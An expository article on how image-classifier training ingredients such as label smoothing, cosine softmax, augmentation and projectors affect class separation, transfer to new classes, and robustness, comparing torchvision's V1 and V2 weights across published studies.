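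Among the nine losses, ordinary cross-entropy had the lowest class separation, 0.349. Class separation was 0.420 for label smoothing, 0.461 for dropout, 0.641 for cosine softmax and 0.845 for squared error. The rank correlation between class separation and average linear-probe accuracy was −0.93.

The nine losses differ in many ways, so the team also varied only the temperature τ within one loss, cosine softmax, which divides each cosine by τ to get a logit. A logit gap of 10 takes a difference of 0.1 between two cosines at τ = 0.01, but a difference of 0.8 at τ = 0.08. At the higher temperature, the network therefore has to pull the features of each class much closer to that class's weights to get the same gap.

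| Temperature τ | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74.9% | 0.236 | 62.9% | 93.6% |
| 0.02 | 77.0% | 0.358 | 58.5% | 91.2% |
| 0.04 | 77.6% | 0.562 | 45.1% | 82.2% |
| 0.06 | 77.5% | 0.693 | 33.3% | 72.7% |
| 0.08 | 77.6% | 0.770 | 25.7% | 63.2% |

Raising τ from 0.04 to 0.08 hardly changes ImageNet accuracy but lowers accuracy on flowers by 19 points. Two checkpoints with the same ImageNet accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how well their features work for a new task. At τ = 0.02, cosine softmax has nearly the same ImageNet accuracy and class separation as ordinary cross-entropy, and its accuracy on cars and flowers is within 3 points of cross-entropy's. This suggests that the degree of class separation matters more than the choice of loss formula.

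Class separation doesn't fully explain the differences in transfer. Logit normalisation separates classes less than the logit penalty does (0.517 against 0.601), yet transfers slightly worse on average. Changing the temperature may also hurt transfer by altering other properties of the features.

In another experiment, Kornblith and colleagues retrained each network's last layer from scratch for the original 1,000 classes, using only 40,000 pictures from the validation set. This time ordinary cross-entropy did worst, and networks with more class separation did substantially better. Their features suit the ImageNet classes even when the pictures are new. The features are too specialised in those classes, which is a different problem from memorising the training pictures.

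### What label smoothing does to similar classes

Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, had already found signs of this specialisation. They treated the last layer's weights for each class as a template w, and compared it with a picture's features x:

‖x − w‖² = ‖x‖² − 2x·w + ‖w‖²

If the templates have about the same length, a larger logit x·w means that the picture is closer to the template w. Label smoothing gives every wrong class the same target, which pushes a picture of a whippet to be equally far from the greyhound and goldfish templates. With ordinary targets, the picture can stay closer to the greyhound template.

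To test this in practice, the team chose three classes at a time, drew the plane through their templates, and projected the pictures' features onto it. Label smoothing changed the classes from broad clusters to much tighter ones at the corners of a regular triangle. The pattern appeared for three architectures on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, even where accuracy was the same, as with Inception-v4, which scored 80.9% on ImageNet with and without label smoothing.

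One of the ImageNet plots showed images of toy poodles, miniature poodles and tench, a kind of fish. With ordinary targets, some poodle images lay closer to the tench cluster than others. Label smoothing nearly erased that variation. An image's resemblance to a tench doesn't help classify it as a poodle, but it may reflect shape, colour or background, which could be useful for another task.

Experiments with knowledge distillation support the idea that label smoothing loses information. In distillation, a small student network learns to reproduce the probabilities of a larger teacher, including the small ones for wrong classes. A teacher trained on handwritten digits with dropout had an error rate of 0.67%, and its student 0.74%. A teacher trained with label smoothing instead of dropout had a lower error rate, 0.59%, but its student's was higher, at 0.91%. The two students differed by only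 17 digits in 10,000, and the teachers also differed in dropout. But on CIFAR-10, students of label-smoothed teachers did no better than students trained without a teacher, and sometimes did worse.

*Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation*, a 2021 reply, reproduced the clusters but interpreted them differently. It argues that tighter clusters also move similar classes further apart, making their features easier to distinguish. That may help a student network that has to learn the same classes, but it doesn't help with a new task that depends on differences within a class. Müller and colleagues didn't test new tasks, so their plots suggest why label smoothing hurts linear probes, but the direct evidence that it does comes from the experiments with nine losses.

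### Augmentation

AutoAugment does not change the targets, so there is no obvious reason for it to erase similarities between classes. Kornblith and colleagues found that it raised ResNet-50's ImageNet accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7%, while class separation barely changed, from 0.349 to 0.353. Combining two of the alternative losses or regularisers did not meaningfully raise accuracy, but adding AutoAugment to three of them still raised it by 0.4 to 0.6 points. AutoAugment therefore seems to work by a different mechanism from the losses and regularisers.

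If class separation is what damages transfer, AutoAugment should do little harm. The team didn't test this prediction, since they measured these networks' accuracy and class separation but not their transfer. Mixup raised ImageNet accuracy to 78.0%. Its effect on transfer is harder to predict because it also changes the targets, and the team didn't report its class separation.

Harun, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?*, did test how augmentation affects accuracy on new classes, but they used only random crops and mirror images. They trained 64 networks, mostly on 100 ImageNet classes, and fitted a linear probe to every layer. In many networks, probe accuracy on new classes rose through the early layers and then fell, a pattern known as the tunnel effect. They measured what fraction of the best layer's accuracy remained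 at the penultimate layer. For example, if the best layer scores 50% and the penultimate layer 32%, the network retains 64%.

In 256 paired comparisons, networks retained 64% on average without augmentation and 78% with it. This is a ratio, so it doesn't show by itself that accuracy on new classes improved. A second measure is more informative:

(ID accuracy − chance) × (accuracy on new classes − chance)

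It rose from 0.15 to 0.25. If accuracy on new classes had not changed, in-distribution accuracy above chance would have had to rise by about two thirds, so augmentation probably improved both.

The pairs differed in training length as well as augmentation. A ResNet-18 made 80 passes through the data with augmentation and 100 without, and a small vision transformer made 40 with and 100 without. Shorter training might have helped the features, though the effect of augmentation was consistent across the analyses. All the networks used label smoothing, so the experiment can't show whether augmentation would have helped as much without it. The results also have little bearing on the choice between an older and a newer ImageNet recipe, because both normally include random crops and mirror images.

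Harun and colleagues also probed eight public networks trained on all 1,000 classes. Most had no tunnel, but torchvision's V2 weights for ResNet-50 had a weak one. So did a ResNet-50 trained without labels, which suggests that the architecture may be the cause. They did not probe the V1 weights, which would have helped to show whether the architecture or the V2 training recipe was responsible.

Sariyildiz, Kalantidis and colleagues tested richer augmentation on the full ImageNet in *No Reason for No Supervision* (2022). They trained ResNet-50s with ordinary cross-entropy and fitted linear probes on 13 transfer datasets. With PyTorch's standard augmentation, a network scored 76.0% on ImageNet, with average log odds of 1.07 on the transfer datasets. Augmentation that included colour changes, blur and other alterations gave 76.4% and 1.08, so transfer barely changed. Training for 800 passes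 over the data instead of 100 gave 76.5% and 1.13.

Multi-crop helped much more. It trains the network on one large crop of each picture and eight small ones, which often show only part of the object. ImageNet accuracy rose to 78.9%, and the log odds rose to 1.23, which is equivalent to accuracy rising from 75% to 77%. Neither a batch nine times larger nor the longer training helped as much, so extra computation alone doesn't explain the gain. The team trained each network only once, so the smallest differences are unreliable, but multi-crop clearly improved ImageNet accuracy without hurting transfer.

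CutMix, like label smoothing, appears to improve ImageNet accuracy but make features less transferable. Sariyildiz and colleagues, citing earlier work, list both methods with dropout as having this effect. "Augmentation" is therefore too broad a category for predicting transfer.

### Trading ImageNet accuracy for transfer

In their main experiment, Sariyildiz and colleagues add a projector, a small network between the feature extractor and the loss, during training. They then discard it and use the features from before it. The loss still rewards separating the 1,000 classes, but the projector can do part of the separating, so the features can keep more information about other differences.

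The networks in the table use cosine softmax. The last column converts the average log odds back into an accuracy.

| Training | ImageNet | Transfer, log odds | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| cosine softmax alone | 76.6% | 0.10 | 52% |
| with multi-crop | 79.7% | 0.25 | 56% |
| with multi-crop and a projector with one hidden layer | 79.8% | 1.15 | 76% |
| the same, two hidden layers | 78.6% | 1.31 | 79% |
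| the same, three hidden layers | 77.5% | 1.33 | 79% |

The top row, from a different laboratory, confirms the earlier warning about cosine softmax. Ordinary cross-entropy scored only slightly lower on ImageNet, but its log odds on the transfer datasets were about 1.1. Cosine softmax used a temperature of 0.1, higher than any in the earlier experiment.

Adding a projector with one hidden layer recovered the lost transfer without lowering ImageNet accuracy. A second layer improved transfer further but lowered ImageNet accuracy by 1.2 points, and a third lowered it by another 1.1 points while barely improving transfer. Widening the hidden layer from 512 to 8,192 units raised the log odds from 0.82 to 1.22 but lowered ImageNet accuracy from 80.0% to 79.4%. A developer who chose the width by ImageNet accuracy alone would pick one of the narrowest projectors, whose features transferred least.

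The team also compared its networks with RSB-A1, a public ResNet-50 trained for 600 passes with a whole recipe optimised for ImageNet. RSB-A1 scores 79.8% on ImageNet, nearly 4 points more than the network with standard augmentation, but its log odds on the transfer datasets are lower, at 0.98 compared with 1.07 for that network. The team's best network for transfer, t-ReX, scores 78.0% on ImageNet, 1.8 points below RSB-A1, but it scores 20.2 points higher on cars, 20.2 higher on aircraft and 7.5 higher on flowers.

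t-ReX beats the plain ResNet-50 on both goals, so the two don't always conflict. But among highly tuned recipes, improving one often made the other worse. All these transfer results come from frozen features, so fine-tuning might again shrink the differences.

### Effects by ingredient

The figures below are changes in percentage points. The transfer figures for the losses and regularisers are averages over eight datasets. Those for the ingredients that Sariyildiz and colleagues tested are converted from log odds. A dash means the study named in the row gives no figure for that test.

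| Ingredient | ID accuracy | Linear probe on new classes | Fine-tuning on new classes | Study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label smoothing | +0.6 | about −1.7 | +0.1 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Dropout | +0.5 | about −1.8 | +0.2 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Extra weight decay on the last layer | +0.7 | −3.5 | +0.2 | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Cosine softmax | +0.9 | about −10 | −1.1 | Kornblith and colleagues |
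| Weight decay throughout, compared with none | much higher | much higher, except on aircraft | – | Kornblith, Shlens and Le |
| AutoAugment | +0.7 | – (class separation unchanged) | – | Kornblith and colleagues |
| Mixup | +1.0 | – | – | Kornblith and colleagues |
| CutMix | higher | lower, from earlier work | – | Sariyildiz and colleagues |
| Random crops and mirror images | probably higher | probably higher | – | Harun and colleagues |
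| Colour changes and blur | +0.4 | about 0 | – | Sariyildiz and colleagues |
| Eight times longer training | +0.1 | about +1 | – | Sariyildiz and colleagues |
| Multi-crop | +2.5 | about +3 | – | Sariyildiz and colleagues |
| Projector with three hidden layers instead of one | −2.3 | about +3 | – | Sariyildiz and colleagues |

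## Torchvision's V1 and V2 weights: how they differ and how they do on shifted pictures

Torchvision's V2 recipe combines label smoothing, mixup and CutMix with stronger augmentation and much longer training. If these ingredients have the same effects together as they did separately, V2 weights should be more accurate than V1 weights on ImageNet's own classes, even in unfamiliar pictures, but may do worse as frozen features for other classes. Published tests of ResNet-50 on shifted pictures let us check the first prediction.

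### From V1 to V2 in twelve steps

For V1, PyTorch's developers trained ResNet-50 for 90 passes over ImageNet in batches of 256 pictures, with only random crops and mirror images as augmentation. They divided the learning rate by 10 after every 30 passes. PyTorch's post on the V2 recipe lists what the developers added and the accuracy after each addition.

| Addition | New setting | ImageNet accuracy | Gain in points |
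|---|---|---|---|
| V1 recipe | – | 76.130% | – |
| Learning-rate schedule | larger batches, warm-up, smooth decline | 76.494% | 0.364 |
| TrivialAugment | one random operation per picture | 76.806% | 0.312 |
| Longer training | 600 passes instead of 90 | 78.606% | 1.800 |
| Random erasing | probability 0.1 | 78.796% | 0.190 |
| Label smoothing | ε = 0.1 | 79.114% | 0.318 |
| Mixup | α = 0.2 | 79.232% | 0.118 |
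| CutMix | α = 1, used in random alternation with mixup | 79.510% | 0.278 |
| Weight decay | 0.00002 instead of 0.0001, none on normalisation layers | 80.036% | 0.526 |
| Smaller training crops | 176 pixels instead of 224 | 80.196% | 0.160 |
| Weight averaging (EMA) | average updated every 32 steps | 80.450% | 0.254 |
| Resizing of test pictures | shorter side 232 pixels instead of 256 | 80.674% | 0.224 |
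| Repeated augmentation | four versions of each picture per batch | 80.858% | 0.184 |

The new schedule uses batches of 1,024 pictures, four times as many as V1. The learning rate climbs to 0.5 during the first five passes and then falls to zero along a cosine curve. The 600 passes make about 751,000 parameter updates, compared with 450,000 for V1. V2 training processes 6.7 times as many pictures but makes only 1.7 times as many updates.

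Two steps concern picture size. A random training crop often shows only part of a photograph, enlarged to fill the frame, so objects tend to look larger in training than in testing. Touvron and colleagues had already described this mismatch, and PyTorch's developers reduced it by training on smaller crops while still testing at 224 pixels. After training, they also tried several ways of resizing the test pictures and chose 232 pixels. This resizing gained 0.224 points without changing the model's parameters, so a small part of V2's published advantage comes from how the user prepares the picture.

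Tal Ben-Nun, an outside contributor, supplied the final step. Lightrun's *Improve the accuracy of Classification models by using SOTA recipes and primitives* reproduces the developers' discussion, in which Ben-Nun explains that each batch contains a quarter as many different photographs as before, but four differently altered versions of each.

Each step's gain in the table depends on the order of the steps. PyTorch's developers call the sequence an idealised and oversimplified account of what they did, and they warn that the figure for longer training is misleading, because more passes with the old recipe would have gained much less. With milder augmentation, Sariyildiz and colleagues gained only 0.1 points from training eight times longer. Longer training accounts for 38% of the total gain in the table, but much of that comes from combining long training with strong augmentation.

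Weight decay is another example. In plain gradient descent, V1's settings shrink a parameter by at most 0.1 × 0.0001, or 0.00001, of its value at each step. The first change in the table raised the learning rate to 0.5, which made the shrinkage up to five times stronger. The later cut in weight decay to 0.00002 brought the maximum back to 0.00001. Some of the 0.526 points credited to weight decay may therefore come from undoing this extra shrinkage.

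Several gains are also small enough to be luck. Mixup's gain of 0.118 points amounts to 59 of the 50,000 pictures. For most rows, the developers report the best of three training runs. The standard errors in Kornblith and colleagues' experiment with nine losses imply that the accuracy of single ResNet-50 runs can have a standard deviation of up to 0.17 points. At that level, the difference between two best-of-three results would have a standard deviation of about 0.18 points from chance alone. The gains from mixup, smaller crops, repeated augmentation and random erasing are all about that size or smaller.

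Label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, the three ingredients that alter the training targets, together contribute 0.71 of the 4.73 points. If the gains from all the ingredients are additive, a recipe without these three would reach about 80.1%. Label smoothing and probably CutMix make frozen features less useful for new classes, so a network trained without them might be a better choice for many users. But the 80.1% is only an estimate, because the table includes no run that leaves out only these three.

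The developers made most of these choices by looking at ImageNet validation accuracy, which risks fitting the recipe to those 50,000 pictures. To reduce this risk, they chose the resizing value on half of the validation set and confirmed it on the other half, used cross-validation for other settings, and checked that the ingredients also helped other architectures without further tuning. A stronger check is to test the finished network on pictures not used in the tuning.

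### Twenty-four pairs with different histories

PyTorch released V2 weights for 24 architectures in 2022 and reported an average accuracy gain of about 3 points. The mean of the 24 published differences is 2.7. PyTorch's *Image classification reference training scripts* record how the developers trained the V1 weights, and the recipes vary a good deal.

| Architectures | Pairs | V1 recipe | Average gain in points |
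|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, -101 and -152 | 3 | 90 passes, basic augmentation | 4.4 |
| ResNeXt-50 and -101, which split layers into parallel groups | 2 | 100 passes, basic augmentation | 3.6 |
| Wide ResNet-50 and -101, with wider layers | 2 | 90 passes, basic augmentation | 3.4 |
| RegNet, a family in graded sizes | 14 | 100 passes, warm-up and cosine schedule | 2.5 |
| MobileNetV3 Large, designed for phones | 1 | 600 passes, AutoAugment, random erasing, averaging of three checkpoints | 1.2 |
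| EfficientNet-B1, a small and efficient network | 1 | weights taken from timm, another model library | 1.2 |
| MobileNetV2, designed for phones | 1 | 300 passes, basic augmentation | 0.3 |

The gain tends to be smaller when the old recipe was already closer to the new one, but network size also matters. The two RegNets that use the least computation gained 1.8 and 2.0 points, while two mid-sized ones with nearly the same old recipe gained 2.6 and 2.9. In the discussion on Lightrun, the developers note that networks for phones are less likely to overfit. Such networks would then gain less from a recipe that consists mostly of ways to prevent overfitting.

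None of the V2 weights were trained with AutoAugment. The training commands can suggest otherwise, because the option that selects TrivialAugment is named "auto-augment". The PyTorch team tried AutoAugment and a related method, RandAugment, for ResNet-50 and found neither better than the simpler TrivialAugment. Among the 23 pairs whose V1 recipe the scripts document, only MobileNetV3's V1 weights were trained with AutoAugment.

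The V1 and V2 training recipes are more alike for MobileNetV3 than for ResNet-50, where almost everything changed. Both MobileNetV3 versions trained for 600 passes over the training data with the same weight decay setting, and both used a searched or random augmentation policy, random erasing and some form of averaging. V2 mainly adds label smoothing, mixup and CutMix, which all alter the training targets, although the optimiser and learning-rate schedule also changed. If V2's features transfer worse for MobileNetV3, the altered targets are therefore a more likely cause than they would be for ResNet-50.

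The V2 recipe varies by architecture. According to the discussion on Lightrun, the developers trained six of the 24 released networks on 176-pixel crops, 17 at the full 224 pixels, and one at 208 pixels, EfficientNet-B1, which is tested at 240. They halved the weight decay for the two MobileNets and cut it to a tenth for EfficientNet-B1. They used repeated augmentation only for ResNet-50 and MobileNetV2. They trained seven architectures both with and without the smaller crops. The larger ResNeXt reached 82.834% accuracy with the smaller crops and 82.812% without them, a difference of 11 pictures.

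"V1" means the first weights that torchvision released for an architecture, whatever the recipe. ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network, has only V1 weights, but PyTorch's developers trained it for 600 passes with TrivialAugment, label smoothing, mixup, CutMix and weight averaging. ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 also have only V1 weights, and those come from the old 90-pass recipe. Comparing all of torchvision's V1 weights with all of its V2 weights would therefore mix recipes as well as architectures. An older recipe can be compared with a newer one only on architectures that have both V1 and V2 weights.

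### What a pair controls

A difference between the two checkpoints in a pair can't come from a larger network or extra data, as it can in a survey of public models, but it could come from any part of the training recipe. Kornblith and colleagues changed only the loss, so they could attribute lower probe accuracy on cars to label smoothing. A comparison of V1 and V2 can't isolate the effect of label smoothing in this way.

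Effects can also cancel. If label smoothing lowered the score on some task by 3 points and longer training raised it by 3, the two checkpoints would tie, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that neither ingredient matters. The tie would still be useful to someone choosing which file to download, since the V2 file comes with both ingredients. Experiments that change one ingredient at a time are better suited to designing the next recipe.

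Each version is also a single trained network. If V2 does half a point better on a small test set, a different random seed might have reversed the result. Testing many architectures helps because random differences between runs partly average out. But 14 of the 24 pairs are RegNets, so the pairs provide less independent evidence than 24 unrelated architectures would. Adding pairs also doesn't show which ingredient of the training recipe caused a difference, since nearly the same ones change together each time.

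The measured gain from V1 to V2 also depends on preprocessing. A researcher can prepare the pictures as PyTorch recommends for each version, which compares the models as a user would run them, or prepare every picture the same way, which compares only the weights. For ResNet-50, this choice can change the measured ImageNet gain by about half a percentage point.

### ResNet-50 on shifted pictures

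In *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?*, Paul Gavrikov and Janis Keuper tested 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. These included torchvision's V2 weights and nine networks from timm trained with other modern recipes, and none of the 48 used outside data. Gavrikov and Keuper prepared the pictures the same way for every network. They also ran every network on the same system, because even small differences in how software decodes a picture can affect the results.

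Their baseline follows the original ResNet recipe. They don't identify it as V1, but its ImageNet accuracy is within ten pictures of V1's, so it probably is V1. A second ordinary network is a useful comparison because it comes from a series trained against adversarial attacks but was trained with an attack strength of zero. The table also includes the average of the six timm networks whose ImageNet accuracies (79.8% to 80.1%) are closest to V2's.

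| Test set | Baseline, probably V1 | Second ordinary network | Six timm networks, average | V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.15% | 75.81% | 79.93% | 80.34% |
| ImageNetV2, new photographs | 63.14% | 63.70% | 68.43% | 69.57% |
| ImageNet-A, selected hard photographs | 0.03% | 1.85% | 10.82% | 16.73% |
| ImageNet-C, artificial corruptions | 41.12% | 40.90% | 50.46% | 50.02% |
| ImageNet-R, paintings, toys and other renditions | 36.16% | 35.76% | 40.48% | 41.62% |
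| ImageNet-Sketch, drawings | 24.09% | 23.50% | 29.35% | 28.44% |

V2 beats both ordinary networks on every test. Its ImageNet accuracy is half a point below PyTorch's figure, partly because Gavrikov and Keuper resized every picture to 256 pixels instead of the 232 that suits V2. The table may therefore slightly understate the accuracy a user would get by following PyTorch's instructions.

On ImageNetV2, the gain over the baseline is 6.4 points. The probit line that Baek and colleagues fitted to other networks predicts a gain of only 4.9 points from these two ImageNet accuracies.

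| Network | ImageNetV2 accuracy predicted by the line | Actual accuracy | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, probably V1 | 64.2% | 63.1% | −1.1 |
| Second ordinary network | 63.8% | 63.7% | −0.1 |
| V2 | 69.1% | 69.6% | +0.5 |

V2 lies on the line or slightly above it. Half a point is within the sampling error of a test with 10,000 pictures, and the nine timm networks range from 1.2 points below the line to 0.2 above. The two ordinary networks differ by a point in effective robustness, so the extra 1.5 points that V2 gains over the baseline should not all be credited to the new recipe. V2's extra gain over the second ordinary network is 0.6 points.

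In the earlier calculation for a pair of models, a recipe effect e below −0.162 would make the newer weights more likely to be worse. Here e is between about +0.02 and +0.04, depending on which ordinary network is used to represent the old recipe. This result is also evidence against the worry that PyTorch's developers mainly fitted the recipe to the 50,000 validation pictures. If they had, V2 should have gained less on ImageNetV2 than the line predicts.

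V2's gain is largest on ImageNet-A, but this is partly because the test consists of pictures that a ResNet-50 had got wrong. The baseline gets only two of the 7,500 right, while the second ordinary network gets about 139. The baseline is therefore probably the network used to select the pictures, or one very close to it, and its score is a poor guide to how ordinary ResNet-50s do on hard pictures. V2 still scores almost 15 points higher than the second network. It has the highest ImageNet-A score of all 48 networks, and the six timm networks with similar ImageNet accuracy range from 7.4% to 15.2%. Differences between modern recipes thus matter far more on ImageNet-A than on ImageNetV2.

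These figures don't show whether V2 is above the trend for ImageNet-A or ImageNet-R. Each set contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so *Validation and Benchmark Results*, a guide to timm's own tests, compares accuracy on each with ImageNet accuracy on the same 200 classes. Gavrikov and Keuper report ImageNet accuracy for all 1,000 classes, and they fit no lines for any of the test sets. Their study also leaves out ObjectNet, the set of household objects in unusual poses, and covers only one of torchvision's 24 pairs of V1 and V2 weights.

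### Corruptions, drawings and the choice of recipe

V2's gain of 8.9 points on ImageNet-C could come partly from having trained on similar changes, since TrivialAugment alters the brightness and contrast of training pictures and ImageNet-C includes corruptions of both kinds. But V2 also gained 10.0 points on a companion set of ten other corruptions, which its makers chose to look different from those in ImageNet-C. Training on changes similar to a few of the corruptions is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement.

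However, training recipes designed for such shifts can do much better. A ResNet-50 trained with both DeepAugment and AugMix scored 75.8% on ImageNet, 4.5 points below V2, but beat V2 by 9.5 points on ImageNet-C, 5.2 on renditions and 4.2 on drawings. A network trained with AugMix alone scored 77.5% on ImageNet and roughly matched V2 on corruptions and drawings. For blurred or noisy pictures, the network trained with both methods would be a better choice than V2, despite its lower ImageNet accuracy.

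A newer recipe can also raise ImageNet accuracy without helping on every shift. The timm recipe known as A3 scored 1.4 points above the baseline on ImageNet and 1.9 above it on ImageNetV2. It was very slightly worse than the baseline on ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, but gained 3.5 points on the companion set of corruptions and 0.5 on drawings. The better-known A1 recipe did much better, beating both ordinary networks on every test in the table. However, A1 also produced the RSB-A1 network, whose frozen features transferred poorly to new classes. A recipe can therefore help with unfamiliar pictures of ImageNet's classes and still produce features that are less useful for other classes.

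Across all 48 networks, the rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the other tests averaged 0.79, excluding adversarial attacks and a set of heavily stylised pictures. So ImageNet accuracy remains a fairly good guide when the architecture is fixed and only the training changes. But some of the networks have ImageNet accuracies as low as 55%, and this wide range helps produce the high correlation.

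Among the best networks, higher ImageNet accuracy tends to go with higher accuracy on ImageNetV2 but lower accuracy on drawings. Nine of the modern recipes, V2 and eight from timm, have ImageNet accuracies between 79.2% and 80.3%. Across these nine, the rank correlation of ImageNet accuracy with ImageNetV2 accuracy is 0.71, and with accuracy on drawings it is −0.74. The two networks with the lowest ImageNet accuracy have the highest scores on drawings, 31.2% and 30.4%, compared with 28.4% for V2. ImageNet-Sketch has about 50,000 pictures, so sampling error explains little of this gap. With only nine networks, eight of them from one library, the negative correlation may not hold for other recipes. Still, V2's higher ImageNet score is no reason to prefer it to timm's networks for drawings, although V2 is clearly better than the old recipe.

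Gavrikov and Keuper looked for a property of networks that would explain such differences. One candidate was shape bias, which they measured with pictures whose shape and texture belong to different classes, such as a bear with the surface of a clock. Shape bias is the share of pictures that a network classifies by shape, out of those it assigns to either class. People average 0.96, the baseline scores 0.21 and V2 scores 0.17. V2 still gained more than 4 points on drawings, which have little texture, whereas it should have lost accuracy if relying more on shape made networks robust. Gavrikov and Keuper also tested two measures of the fine and coarse detail that networks use, and one of the range of detail in which added noise disrupts recognition. None of the candidates explained performance across all the tests, and several correlations from earlier studies disappeared once every network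 had the same architecture.

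## V1 against V2 on new classes: twenty pairs and nine datasets

On images of ImageNet's own classes, the V2 ResNet-50 beat the V1 ResNet-50 under every shift. But label smoothing and several other ingredients of V2 training gave reason to expect V1 to do better on new classes, at least with frozen features. Chou and colleagues tested this on 20 architectures for which torchvision offers both V1 and V2 weights. They froze each network and trained linear probes on nine datasets, which gives 180 comparisons between V1 and V2. V2 has the higher ImageNet accuracy in every pair, so choosing by ImageNet accuracy always selects V2. That choice was right in 67 of the 180 comparisons (37.22%).

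So the version with lower ImageNet accuracy usually had the better features. But the size of its lead depends heavily on the dataset, and some of the 180 comparisons provide no evidence about old and new recipes.

### Eleven convolutional pairs, dataset by dataset

The paper's main table covers 14 of the 20 pairs, chosen because certain measurements of their ImageNet features gave a clear prediction of the winner. Three of the 14 are vision transformers, which need separate treatment, so the table below is a recount for the other 11, all convolutional networks. Changes are in percentage points of probe accuracy.

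| Dataset | Classes | Pairs with V1 ahead | Average change from V1 to V2 | Largest loss with V2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 100 aircraft variants | 10 | −12.5 | −17.4 |
| Cars | 196 makes and models | 10 | −7.0 | −13.5 |
| Flowers | 102 kinds of flower | 10 | −4.5 | −9.1 |
| iNaturalist | over 8,000 species | 9 | −3.8 | −8.4 |
| Skin lesions | 7 diagnoses | 11 | −1.7 | −3.4 |
| Food | 101 dishes | 10 | −1.4 | −4.5 |
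| Textures | 47 kinds of texture | 6 | −0.5 | −4.1 |
| Places | 365 kinds of scene | 5 | +0.1 | −1.9 |
| Pets | 37 cat and dog breeds | 2 | +0.6 | −0.5 |

V1 is ahead in 73 of the 99 comparisons, though some of its leads are negligible. One of its 11 wins on skin lesions is by 0.03 points, which is at most three of the dataset's 10,015 pictures. If we count only differences of at least one point, V1 is ahead in 60 comparisons and V2 in 12.

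The aircraft results are the most striking. The new recipe raised the ImageNet accuracy of RegNetY-16GF, a large RegNet model, by 2.5 points, but its probe accuracy on aircraft fell by about a third, from 41.60% to 27.26%. Nine other pairs lost between 6.7 and 17.4 points on aircraft, far more than chance could produce in a test of any reasonable size.

Pets are different because most of the breeds are also ImageNet classes, so this probe is close to a test on ImageNet itself. A recipe that separates ImageNet's classes more cleanly should help here, and V2 is ahead in nine of the 11 pairs. Label smoothing alone also helped on pets and hurt on cars.

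Aircraft are close to the opposite extreme because ImageNet has a single airliner class. Training therefore never rewards a network for telling one version of the Boeing 737 from another. If the V2 recipe pulls the features of all airliners closer together, ImageNet accuracy may rise while the differences between variants shrink. The probe accuracies fit this explanation but don't establish it. Related classes in ImageNet don't always help V2. ImageNet contains many animals, yet V1 is ahead on iNaturalist in nine pairs, probably because most of the 8,000 species require finer distinctions than ImageNet's classes do.

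On scenes, V1 is ahead in the five smallest networks and V2 in the six larger ones. The split is nearly the same on textures. A small network may have less room for information that its 1,000 training classes don't need, so a recipe that specialises the features could hurt it more. The experiment wasn't designed to test this explanation.

### Three transformer pairs that compare something else

Torchvision has no V2 weights for any vision transformer. Chou and colleagues included three vision transformers by pairing two versions of SWAG, a set of networks that Meta first trained to predict the hashtags of Instagram pictures. Their "V1" is SWAG_LINEAR, for which Meta fitted only a new linear classifier to ImageNet. Their "V2" is SWAG_E2E, for which Meta fine-tuned the whole network on ImageNet.

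The "V1" features in these pairs have therefore never been adapted to ImageNet. Comparing them with "V2" shows how fine-tuning on ImageNet changes features learned from a much larger collection. It doesn't show the effect of replacing an older ImageNet recipe with a newer one.

The features without ImageNet training were better on seven of nine datasets for the smallest transformer, ViT-B/16, and on four for ViT-L/16. For the largest, ViT-H/14, they were better on only one and tied on flowers at 99.64%. On aircraft, V2's worst dataset among the convolutional networks, accuracy instead rose for all three transformers, from 43.05% to 50.10% for ViT-B/16, from 45.48% to 55.84% for ViT-L/16 and from 46.91% to 55.17% for ViT-H/14.

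Picture size may be part of the reason. PyTorch lists three to six times as much computation per picture for the SWAG_E2E versions, which suggests that they take larger pictures. Chou and colleagues describe resizing everything to 224 by 224 pixels. If they did so here too, the fine-tuned versions ran on smaller pictures than they were built for. If they used larger ones, the extra detail could explain some of the gain on aircraft.

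Without the transformers, V2 won 53 of 153 comparisons, or 35%. The overall figure of 37.22% slightly overstates how often V2 won among the real recipe pairs.

### Mostly a result about RegNets

V1 won 74% of the comparisons among the 11 convolutional pairs in the paper's table, but only about 65% among all 17 convolutional pairs, so the table somewhat overstates V1's advantage. A poster that Chou and colleagues presented at ICLR 2026, a machine learning conference, adds a ResNeXt pair in which V1 was ahead on five of nine datasets. Subtracting V2's known wins from its total of 67 leaves it ahead in about 23 of the 45 comparisons for the five remaining pairs.

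According to the paper's list of architectures, four of the five are ResNet-50, ResNet-101, MobileNetV2 and EfficientNet-B1. Neither the paper's table nor the poster gives probe accuracies for ResNet-50, the most widely studied of these networks.

The next table groups the 12 convolutional pairs that have published results. A RegNet's name gives its computation per picture, so 400MF means about 400 million operations and 16GF about 16 billion.

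| Architecture | Gain on ImageNet | Comparisons with V1 ahead | Average change over nine datasets | Change on aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four small RegNets, 400MF to 1.6GF | +2.4 | 32 of 36 | −5.7 | −15.6 |
| Four large RegNets, 8GF to 32GF | +2.5 | 26 of 36 | −3.2 | −14.1 |
| ResNet-152 | +4.0 | 7 of 9 | −2.9 | −12.3 |
| ResNeXt | +3.6 | 5 of 9 | −2.0 | −8.1 |
| MobileNetV3 Large | +1.2 | 7 of 9 | −1.6 | −6.7 |
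| Wide ResNet-50 | +3.1 | 1 of 9 | +2.6 | +0.4 |

V1 wins 58 of 72 comparisons on RegNets, but only 20 of 36 on the other four architectures in the table. If we include the five pairs without published figures, at most one of which is a RegNet, V1 wins roughly half the comparisons outside the RegNet family. Counting wins understates V2's disadvantage, because its losses on aircraft and cars tend to be much larger than its gains elsewhere. Still, "V1 transfers better" is a safe summary only for RegNets, because the better weights for other architectures depend on the task.

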